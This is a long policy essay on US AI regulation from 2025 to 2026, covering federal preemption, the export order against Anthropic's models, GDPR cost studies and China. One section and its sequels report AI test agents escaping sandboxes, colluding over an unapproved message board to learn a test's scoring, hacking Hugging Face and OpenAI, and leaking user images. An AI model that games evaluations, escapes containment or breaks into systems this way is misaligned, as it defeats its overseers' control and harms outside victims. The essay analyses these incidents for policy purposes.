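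## Federal preemption and the AI incidents of 2026

Thierer wanted Congress to stop states from passing laws like Colorado's. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" moratorium that would bar states from regulating AI specifically but let them enforce their general laws. Several versions reached Congress over the next two years, but none became law. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers, which gave supporters of regulation real examples to cite instead of hypothetical ones.

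### The learning period

In May 2025 Thierer told a House subcommittee that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. He asked its members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance rules and liability threats. The full committee had just approved a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill.

The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on that entrepreneur, because most bills die. States enacted only about 100 AI measures in 2025, many of them on subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. Thierer (2025) told another subcommittee in September that more than 1,000 bills were "already pending", but he cited an article from May, and most state legislatures had finished for the year by September. His complaint about inconsistent definitions is stronger, because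 a few laws are enough to cause that problem. If two states define "high risk" AI differently, a company operating in both has to deal with the difference even if the other 48 do nothing.

He offered two precedents, both narrower than his proposal. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 only stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A 2004 law limited the regulation of commercial human spaceflight, but it restrained a federal agency rather than the states, and companies still needed a launch licence. It also let the agency restrict a design or practice that had caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. A moratorium on AI laws would have been easier to defend in 2026 if it had included a similar exception.

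The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Thierer called this version a path forward. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) repeated the figure of 1,000 bills and called them a tangle that start-ups could not navigate.

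In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* made that case, but conceded that the states rushing to regulate AI also had the highest rates of AI adoption. This doesn't show that regulation is harmless, since most of the laws are too new to have had much effect.

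On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (McGarry, 2026) praised it as an alternative to the "fearful and timid perception of technology" McGarry saw in California, Colorado and New York. In June a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The proposed period had fallen from ten years to five and then three, but Congress still had not agreed to it by December.

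### Why they want a federal rule

Federal preemption is an odd cause for writers who distrust central power. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, as did state legislators, including Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues. Their paper *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* lists deepfakes, job losses and the exploitation of vulnerable workers and consumers among the risks of AI.

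Thierer answered the charge of inconsistency in his September testimony. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that states cannot put up barriers to one another's trade. A company usually offers the same AI model nationwide, so it has to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. If California's rules apply in practice to the whole country, a state that prefers lighter rules can't try them, which weakens the common defense of state laws as experiments from which other states can learn. On this view, a federal law protects other states from having California's rules imposed on them.

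The answer works well for rules on how companies train models, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. It is weaker for rules on how a local employer or landlord uses AI. Thierer recognises this difference. He would have Congress override state laws on frontier models and state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States could keep their general laws and still set rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

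Thierer values experiment because people learn from failure, and legislators can learn from it too. Colorado passed a law that nobody could make work and replaced it before it took effect, and other states could learn from the mistake. A federal law with the same faults would have applied to the whole country. Thierer could reply that California's mistakes already affect the whole country.

His other precedents for preemption are federal laws on airlines, railways and medical devices. In all three industries a federal agency regulates safety, and makers of the riskiest medical devices need federal approval before they can sell them. These precedents support replacing state rules with federal ones, but not the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules for frontier models without replacing them.

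Thierer had moved some way towards a federal replacement by September 2025. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said Congress could give it more authority and money. He also accepted that Congress might consider transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". These proposals are more demanding than a learning period. A national rule also appeals to people who want stricter control. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security.

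### The online safety trade

In June 2026 reporters learned that the White House was considering a compromise in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills and Congress would override some state AI laws in return. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Josh Withrow and Thierer told Congress and the companies to reject the compromise.

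Withrow and Thierer objected most to the Kids Online Safety Act, which in their reading would make platforms remove anything that might promote harms as vague as "anxiety". Another bill would make app stores check the age of everyone with a mobile phone. They thought both bills would violate the First Amendment. They also expected little in return, only a "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave existing state laws in place and add new federal rules.

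Thierer had wanted preemption for two years but rejected it on these terms, which is some evidence that he opposes regulation on principle and does not simply accept whatever the industry is offered.

### The order against Anthropic

The day after that article appeared, the federal government intervened in the AI market more abruptly than any state had. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. Anthropic had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it.

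The government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, Anthropic maintained that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Two days after the order, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Thierer attacked it in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026), comparing it to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explanation. They had already opposed a licensing agency for AI models, and feared the country was now heading for something "far worse". They expected companies to hold back new models if officials could withdraw them at any time for secret reasons.

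R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds practical objections. Export controls work on physical goods because inspectors can count and trace them, but anyone can disguise their location online, and an American could use the model and forward the answers abroad. The order also contradicted Trump's own policy. Two weeks earlier, he had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models, which cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. The legal basis looked weak too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that Commerce had justified a restriction on foreigners from everywhere by citing a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, such as Russia and China.

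The technopanic argument is strongest here. Officials made an alarming claim on evidence the public could not check, as they had about Iraq. Brito and Watkins had asked in 2011 for the kind of published evidence that Lutnick's letter lacked. The government may have had better reasons than it gave, and secrecy is sometimes justified while attackers can still exploit a flaw. But it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

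Chilson and Thierer are less convincing when they blame Anthropic. They write that no firm "has done more to whip up a panic" about frontier models, and quote David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused the company of using fear to get regulations that suit it. Anthropic had called for governments to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In this dispute, though, the government called the danger serious and Anthropic called it minor. Chilson and Thierer suggest that the order may still have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for licensing. It is hard to see what evidence could refute their theory if it treats even the loss of Anthropic's best products as a partial victory for the company.

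They end by asking Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", run by civilians under clear standards, although both had signed a letter against SB 1047.

### What the agents did

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability. According to the first account, reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), they had worked out that the answers were probably stored at Hugging Face and that stealing them was easier than solving the problems.

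METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, noted that the agents had also hacked OpenAI itself. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI but had similar trouble.

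Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

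The incidents did real but limited damage, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, reports in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a private Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments had gone wrong, though most may have been trivial.

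### Actual harm

Thierer and his colleagues have set several standards for when a government should act, and the incidents meet some of them.

| Standard | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Actual harms, not hypothetical ones" (the 2024 primer) | Yes | Agents broke into real systems and leaked private images |
| "Clear harm or market failure" (the 2012 paper) | Yes | The costs fell on outsiders who had not agreed to the tests |
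| Highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm (the 2016 book) | No | The harm was immediate, and nobody can recall a leaked image, but it was not catastrophic |

Their own standards, then, justify considering a law to prevent or punish break-ins like these. They don't justify a ban on advanced AI, because the 2016 test reserves that kind of precaution for catastrophes. The first two standards don't determine which law to pass. Under Thierer's framework, lawmakers would still have to compare costs and benefits and look for less restrictive alternatives.

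The incidents also weaken R Street's earlier argument against SB 1047, that the law should punish misuse of AI and leave its development alone. Nobody misused a model in these cases, so a law limited to misuse would have had no user to punish. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the companies had not released the models involved and that the harm came from how the companies tested them.

In the same letter, R Street had called the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". These included attacks causing at least $500 million of damage, and nothing on that scale happened in 2026. But one of the bill's categories was a model acting with little human oversight and doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, and that conduct is no longer theoretical, though damage on that scale still is.

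It is hard to know how much a small accident reveals about a larger one. The attack showed that agents could coordinate and escape a test environment without their developer noticing. It didn't show that they could cause a disaster, or that they wanted to. It is still reason to think a disaster more likely than before, because a step that sceptics had doubted turned out to be possible. A rule that counts only the damage already done would ignore this evidence. Wildavsky's case for resilience depends on learning from small errors before large ones occur, so it gives little support for ignoring near misses.

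### How the critics responded

The R Street Institute's main reply is Mark Dalton's *Containment Failure* (2026). Dalton accepts that agents escaped their test environments and got into outside systems without permission, but says the news set off a "panic response" because people described the software in human terms. He prefers to treat the incidents as a cybersecurity problem.

This is a sensible way to look at them, and security engineers will certainly have to do much of the work. But it changes less than Dalton's language suggests, because a company whose software breaks into another company has a serious problem whether or not the software "wanted" anything. The description does affect the remedy. If the only cause was a badly configured test environment, companies can fix the configuration. Agents that find new ways out and cooperate in using them may be harder to contain as they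 become more capable, and METR's findings fit that description better than a configuration error.

People who want more regulation have made the same complaint about language. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents helps OpenAI by drawing investigators' attention away from the managers who designed the tests. Like Dalton, they want less talk of rebellious machines, but they want investigators to hold the company responsible.

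Others suspected hype. The law professor Kate Klonick wrote in Lawfare that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement" for how powerful its models are. This resembles Weiss-Blatt's idea of "AI Panic Marketing", and OpenAI did sign Hugging Face up to use the same models for defence. Some people went further and called the whole attack a stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects that theory because OpenAI didn't notice the attack for several days and law enforcement got involved. A company can exploit a real accident for publicity, and the evidence for this one doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone.

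The incidents changed some minds on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* concedes that "AI doomers" who want more oversight "have a point". Bruce Schneier, a security expert outside the free-market group, reached a conclusion closer to Thierer's. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he writes that control is futile without global rules, which look impossible, so governments should concentrate on defence.

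### Whether existing law is enough

In 2025 Thierer repeated his argument to Congress that existing law could deal with harms from AI. The Hugging Face attack is a fairly favourable case for this argument, because breaking into computers was illegal long before AI and the victim knows who was responsible.

A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general responded by opening investigations. In September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general brought his own case in November, arguing that the company should have foreseen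 the attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because his company was the main victim. But he also wants companies to report attacks by AI agents publicly (The New York Sun, *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*), so he does not think existing law covers everything.

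One of at least three gaps concerns intent. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it is unclear whose intent counts when software breaks in during a test that no employee meant to reach the outside world.

Negligence law also has gaps. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, courts should extend negligence law to cover economic and emotional injuries and let the victim's case reach a jury without further proof of exactly what the developer did wrong. If the law needs both changes, some victims still have no remedy. Hugging Face could probably show that OpenAI had been careless, but it had an unusually full investigation to draw on.

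The third gap, disclosure, seems the most important, because nobody can sue over an incident they don't know about. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but LawAI thinks it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face attack met their definitions, and New York's law is not yet in force. OpenAI did report the attack to European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Thierer should find a clearer duty to report acceptable, since it belongs under resilience on his scale and he has said he is open to federal transparency rules.

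At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley summarized the case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that liability gives companies a reason to find dangers before they release a system. Advocates of permissionless innovation have always relied on this remedy, and it may well work for incidents of this size. Steven Shavell's objection to liability applies to much larger incidents, in which a company could not pay for the damage.

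The existing-law argument is also in tension with preemption, because much of the existing law is state law. Thierer would keep general state laws such as the one on computer access, but a broader federal statute could accidentally preempt them, leaving courts with fewer laws to apply.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the act's provisions some of the most radical ever proposed in an American bill.

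This bill is a ban, unlike SB 1047, whose critics exaggerated when they called it one. The bill belongs under prohibition on Thierer's scale and fails his 2016 test unless superintelligence is both catastrophic and highly probable. Its supporters would say the test requires too much certainty about an irreversible disaster.

Thierer and Thielman point to the cost of a pause, citing a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Investment on that scale had already contributed to economic growth, and a pause would put some of it at risk. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before a pause, but the amount invested in a technology is not evidence that it is safe.

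Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction in Sanders's wider programme, because he wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies and share in their profits, which a pause would reduce. The two aims are in tension but don't really contradict each other, since someone could want a share of the income from today's AI and still oppose building superintelligence. Thierer and Thielman suggest that the real aim may be government control of the industry, but they offer no evidence about motive beyond the bills.

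Some of the bill's likely supporters preferred a narrower approach. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), published on the left-wing news site Common Dreams, recommends limits on what agents are authorised to do, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment. These measures address what happened at Hugging Face more directly than a limit on a model's intelligence would.

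### The midterms and the bills in Congress

McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate by September. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer predicted that they would investigate and issue subpoenas but pass no comprehensive AI law. He expected states to fill the gap with more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, which he called "fear-based red tape". Deepfakes, at least, have already hurt people, so fear alone seems unlikely to explain the laws against them.

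Members of Congress had proposed a wide range of measures by December. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the mildest. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* and *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, both from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cover two that followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The newsletter Transformer compared three larger proposals in early December.

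| Proposal | What it would do | Place on Thierer's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency publish standards and best practices for securing agents | Resilience |
| Security audit bill | Require independent audits of the most powerful models | Anticipatory regulation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require incident reports and a way to shut models down; let the government halt a model; fine companies up to $20 million a day | Anticipatory regulation, with prohibition in an emergency |
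| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator that evaluates models and can block dangerous ones, without binding safety standards | Anticipatory regulation, with prohibition of dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Anticipatory regulation (a licence) |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies; make developers liable for unintended actions against outsiders; allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Anticipatory regulation, with liability after the fact |
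| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development and ban superintelligence | Prohibition |

The kill switch bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models that cost $100 million or more in computing power. Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, declined to support it.

The free-market writers could accept the first bill in the table fairly easily. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act also fits their preference for dealing with harm after it occurs. But none of the three larger proposals would override stronger state laws, so they would add federal regulation without the preemption that was supposed to come with it.

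### Where free-market writers disagree

The group that opposed SB 1047 no longer agrees on what should replace it. Dean Ball is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. He still opposes broad regulation in advance but takes some risks from highly capable models seriously, especially those involving cyberattacks and biology. In 2025 he proposed that licensed private bodies check developers' safety and that developers who pass get some protection from lawsuits.

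Kristian Stout rejects this kind of scheme in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), published on the blog Truth on the Market. Stout argues that private verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the state would end up nearly as involved as before. Developers would also pay the verifiers, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Stout would rather control access to particular dangerous capabilities, perhaps by checking the identity of customers who want them, and spread defensive AI as widely as possible.

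His objection about who pays is serious, and supporters of private oversight need to answer it. Two months later, the Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in his own proposal. Checking customers would not have stopped the attack, because there was no customer. An outside verifier with access to OpenAI's test environment might have noticed that it was insecure, although METR and others found out how the attack worked only afterwards.

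Ball's colleague Blaine Dillingham also reacted differently from R Street. His post for the Foundation for American Innovation, *Control Failure: Governing AI that wants to escape*, is mainly about the loss of control. He is careful to say that the models were trying to escape as a step towards a better test score, not for its own sake. Dalton might accept that description, but he treats the public's alarm as the problem to correct.

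The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has moved towards conditional support for a federal AI framework. In May 2026 its policy analyst Juan Londono warned the Trump administration against meeting every advance in AI with "panic and heavier regulation". By October, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono thought a federal framework like one from Senator Maria Cantwell could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrode state laws. After the midterms, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto would push Democrats towards a moderate law. Nine days earlier, Thierer had expected the same Congress to pass no comprehensive law.

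## The evidence on Europe, China and the cost of regulation

Free-market writers disagree about which federal AI law they could accept, but they usually cite Europe as the example to avoid. Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation", while America had let computing and the internet be "born free". The economic case makes three claims:

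- light regulation since the 1990s made American technology companies dominant;
- precautionary regulation ruined Europe's technology industry;
- similar rules in America would hand the lead in AI to China.

Both sides of the debate accept that Europe trails America in technology. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford 2024) reports that European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent. American companies also invest six times as much in AI as European companies do. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, cites these figures even though she does not think regulation is the main reason for the gap.

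Commentators disagree about why Europe's digital economy trails America's. In September 2025 Thierer told Congress that "the evidence shows" Europe's regulatory approach "devastated" its digital economy, and cited two *Wall Street Journal* articles. He also credited America's lead to its own policy approach, citing an earlier statement of his.

Legal scholars have made the causal argument more carefully. Bradford summarises Anupam Chander, who credits Silicon Valley's success partly to American laws that protected websites from lawsuits and put few limits on their use of personal data. Tal Zarsky doubted that Facebook, Gmail or Amazon would exist if the whole world had strictly followed Europe's 1995 data protection directive. These arguments at least concern laws that were early enough that they could have affected these companies' growth. Europe's better-known privacy law, the General Data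 Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, when Google was almost 20 years old. The EU's AI Act did not impose duties on general-purpose models until August 2025, so it is a poor explanation for why ChatGPT came from California in 2022.

### What the GDPR cost

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. Because the law began to apply on a single day, 25 May 2018, economists could look for changes around that date.

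The most striking result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, presumably because developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually get 32 percent less benefit from apps. These findings give quantitative support to Thierer's argument for experiment.

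The numbers are open to doubt because the GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is, which left almost no unaffected apps for comparison. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, pointed to another cause: Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, well before the law applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had in the period before.

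This objection seems right about the apps that disappeared. It is weaker on new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that their number had also halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge did not affect. Apple had its own clean-up, though, and in 2017 began rejecting apps built from templates. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law did stop some apps, as Kollnig and Binns accept it may have, but probably far fewer than a third.

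Studies of venture capital have a better comparison group, since the law affected American start-ups much less. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reported in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, and by about 31 percent for the companies that relied most on data. The effects were largest in the first six months.

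A fall relative to America can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and 10 moved across. Europe would have lost 10 percent of its deals, but its remaining 90 would be 18 percent fewer than America's 110. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a worry.

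In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) then looked at which investors had pulled back. EU deals led by American investors fell 20.63 percent. Deals by European investors fell 12.98 percent, but this was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led, which made up for part of the decline.

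The law also affected ordinary websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 sites and reports that weekly visits fell 4.88 percent after three months and 10.02 percent after 18 months. The smallest sites had some of the largest losses, although visits rose at nearly a quarter of all the sites.

Critics of the GDPR are therefore right that it had real costs, and that small and new companies bore many of them. The studies provide much less evidence about its benefits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, though that trend had begun before the GDPR.

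The costs are also too small to explain the gap with the United States. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Even if the GDPR had cut investment by the full 26 percent throughout that decade, which it did not, the EU would have averaged only about 0.27 percent without it.

### Bradford's explanation and the replies

Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four other differences:

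- Market: an American start-up can sell to the whole country fairly easily, while a European one faces different laws, cultures and politics in each member state.
- Capital: European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks dislike risk.
- Bankruptcy: European laws favour creditors, so a founder who fails pays dearly for it.
- Migration: the EU has no common visa that lets skilled foreigners work throughout the union.

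The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) notes that she does not claim the list is complete and accepts that digital regulation sometimes impedes innovation. Figures from Jia and colleagues support her point about capital. Since 2013, America has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.

Britain provides a rough test because it followed EU privacy law until it left the union and has kept most of it since. Bradford reports that 14 of the world's 100 most valuable private start-ups in January 2024 were European, six of them British. Britain has about 68 million people and the EU about 450 million, so Britain had roughly five times as many of these companies per person. The numbers are tiny and Britain has other advantages, such as its language, but privacy rules that are nearly the same in both places can't explain the difference.

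The best reply to Bradford is that her causes are not separate from regulation. Europe's shortage of capital makes it depend on foreign investors, and American investors led fewer deals there after the GDPR. In a report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed both weak venture funding and the regulatory burden that young companies face. Bankruptcy law and visa rules are also regulation, in a broad sense. Thierer could even cite Bradford's first cause, that differing national rules hold companies back, in favour of federal preemption. That argument supports a single national rule, but the rule could be strict or lenient.

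A second reply is that early laws do harm that comparisons between countries overlook. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that technology-specific laws entrench the largest companies and suppress experiments. Dickinson also agrees with Thierer that existing law can handle most new problems. Bradford reports evidence for part of this argument. Large American companies had spent an average of $16 million each on GDPR compliance by May 2018, and smaller companies had fewer resources for it.

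Bradford also argues that regulation can encourage innovation, but her main example is weak. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Users gained privacy and Apple's advertising business grew, but Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, so some of Apple's gain came from a competitor. Bradford accepts that Apple was following its own strategy as well as responding to European law.

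*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and calls the sacrifice of innovation to regulation "largely illusory". It cites a British scheme in which financial companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that completed the tests successfully later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others. But investors would probably have preferred many of those companies anyway, since they were good enough to pass. The GDPR studies are better evidence, and they found real costs.

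### Public money and the early internet

Thierer credits America's success to the policies of the 1990s, including the Clinton administration's 1997 framework. By then the government had been paying for the internet for almost 30 years. The Defense Department funded ARPAnet, which began operating in 1969, and then TCP/IP, the rules that let different networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation paid for the network that carried much of the internet's long-distance traffic until 1995. Public money also supported the University of Illinois centre that produced Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, and the Stanford library project on which Google's founders worked as students.

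In the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton writes that America's lead in software was built on open technologies such as Linux and TCP/IP, not on "government control". TCP/IP was open, but it was also a government project.

None of this refutes the case for light regulation, because private companies still needed permission to make money from the network that public money had built. But if America needed both the public money and the permission, leaving AI companies alone would provide only the permission.

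Public research was not enough either. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a publicly funded European laboratory, and a student in Helsinki started Linux, but Americans built most of the giant companies that used these inventions. This suggests that Europe's trouble was turning inventions into large businesses rather than a general shortage of ideas. That fits Bradford's account of markets and capital, and it is also compatible with Zarsky's view that privacy law got in the way.

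### From privacy law to frontier developers

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including one-person app developers. California's SB 53 mainly affects the largest AI developers, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't have to file anything under it. If complying with SB 53 cost as much as the GDPR cost a large American company, a developer just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 3 percent of one year's revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because SB 53 requires much less.

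The two laws also impose different kinds of cost. The GDPR limited the use of personal data, which many companies relied on for revenue. Among the German developers who made money from advertising, 38 percent said their revenue had fallen. The other law requires companies to publish a safety framework and report accidents, which takes staff time but doesn't change the product they sell.

The finding about uncertainty applies better to AI regulation. Jia and colleagues think investors held back partly because it was unclear what would count as compliance, and because the big platforms that start-ups relied on announced their own plans only at the last moment. SB 1047 would have created some similar uncertainty, since it did not specify exactly how much risk was "unreasonable".

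Colorado's original AI Act covered ordinary businesses, many of which had no lawyers who understood AI, so it resembled the GDPR much more closely than SB 53 does. Free-market critics can fairly cite the GDPR studies against laws like Colorado's.

The studies are a poor guide to the strictest proposals in Congress. Companies didn't need an official's approval to launch an app under the GDPR, so its record can't show how much harm delays from licensing frontier models would do. Any delay would also affect start-ups that depend on those models, even though the law would not apply to them directly.

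### China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values", and the company must use lawful training data. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. In practice these rules are close to the licensing that Thierer opposes, and much stricter than SB 53.

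Chinese companies advanced quickly all the same. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that surprised policymakers in Washington. In testimony to another House subcommittee that April, under the heading "China Has Caught Up", Thierer (2025) said he was "as stunned as all of you". Dalton wrote in July 2026 that Zhipu's open model GLM 5.2 performed within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. But models with similar test scores can differ more on difficult work. The best open models in the world are Chinese, though they are still some months behind the strongest American systems.

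So regulation does not necessarily make a country lose the race, but those who argue that it does have some good answers. China's rules exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so they interfere little with training. China's internet industry also grew up before most of its rules existed. Bradford quotes Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, as saying that the early lack of regulation allowed his company to thrive. And China might be further ahead without the rules.

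All of that may be true, but if talent, investment and a huge home market can outweigh strict rules in China, then a lack of capital and a divided market could hold Europe back even under lenient rules, as Bradford argues. The content of rules also seems to matter more than their number.

Dalton gives a more specific example of losing ground to rivals. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, and Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction" of some frontier models. Although Zhipu must have developed the model before the order, the order gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try a competitor. This is good evidence against suddenly taking products off the market, but it has little bearing on a law that lets companies keep selling while they publish their safety plans.

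He also argues that restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos model did not contain its hacking abilities, which appeared elsewhere within weeks. If abilities spread that fast, a safety rule in one country will not contain them for long, but no country can keep a long lead either. That weakens the argument for giving up safety rules to win.

### The critics' own fear appeals

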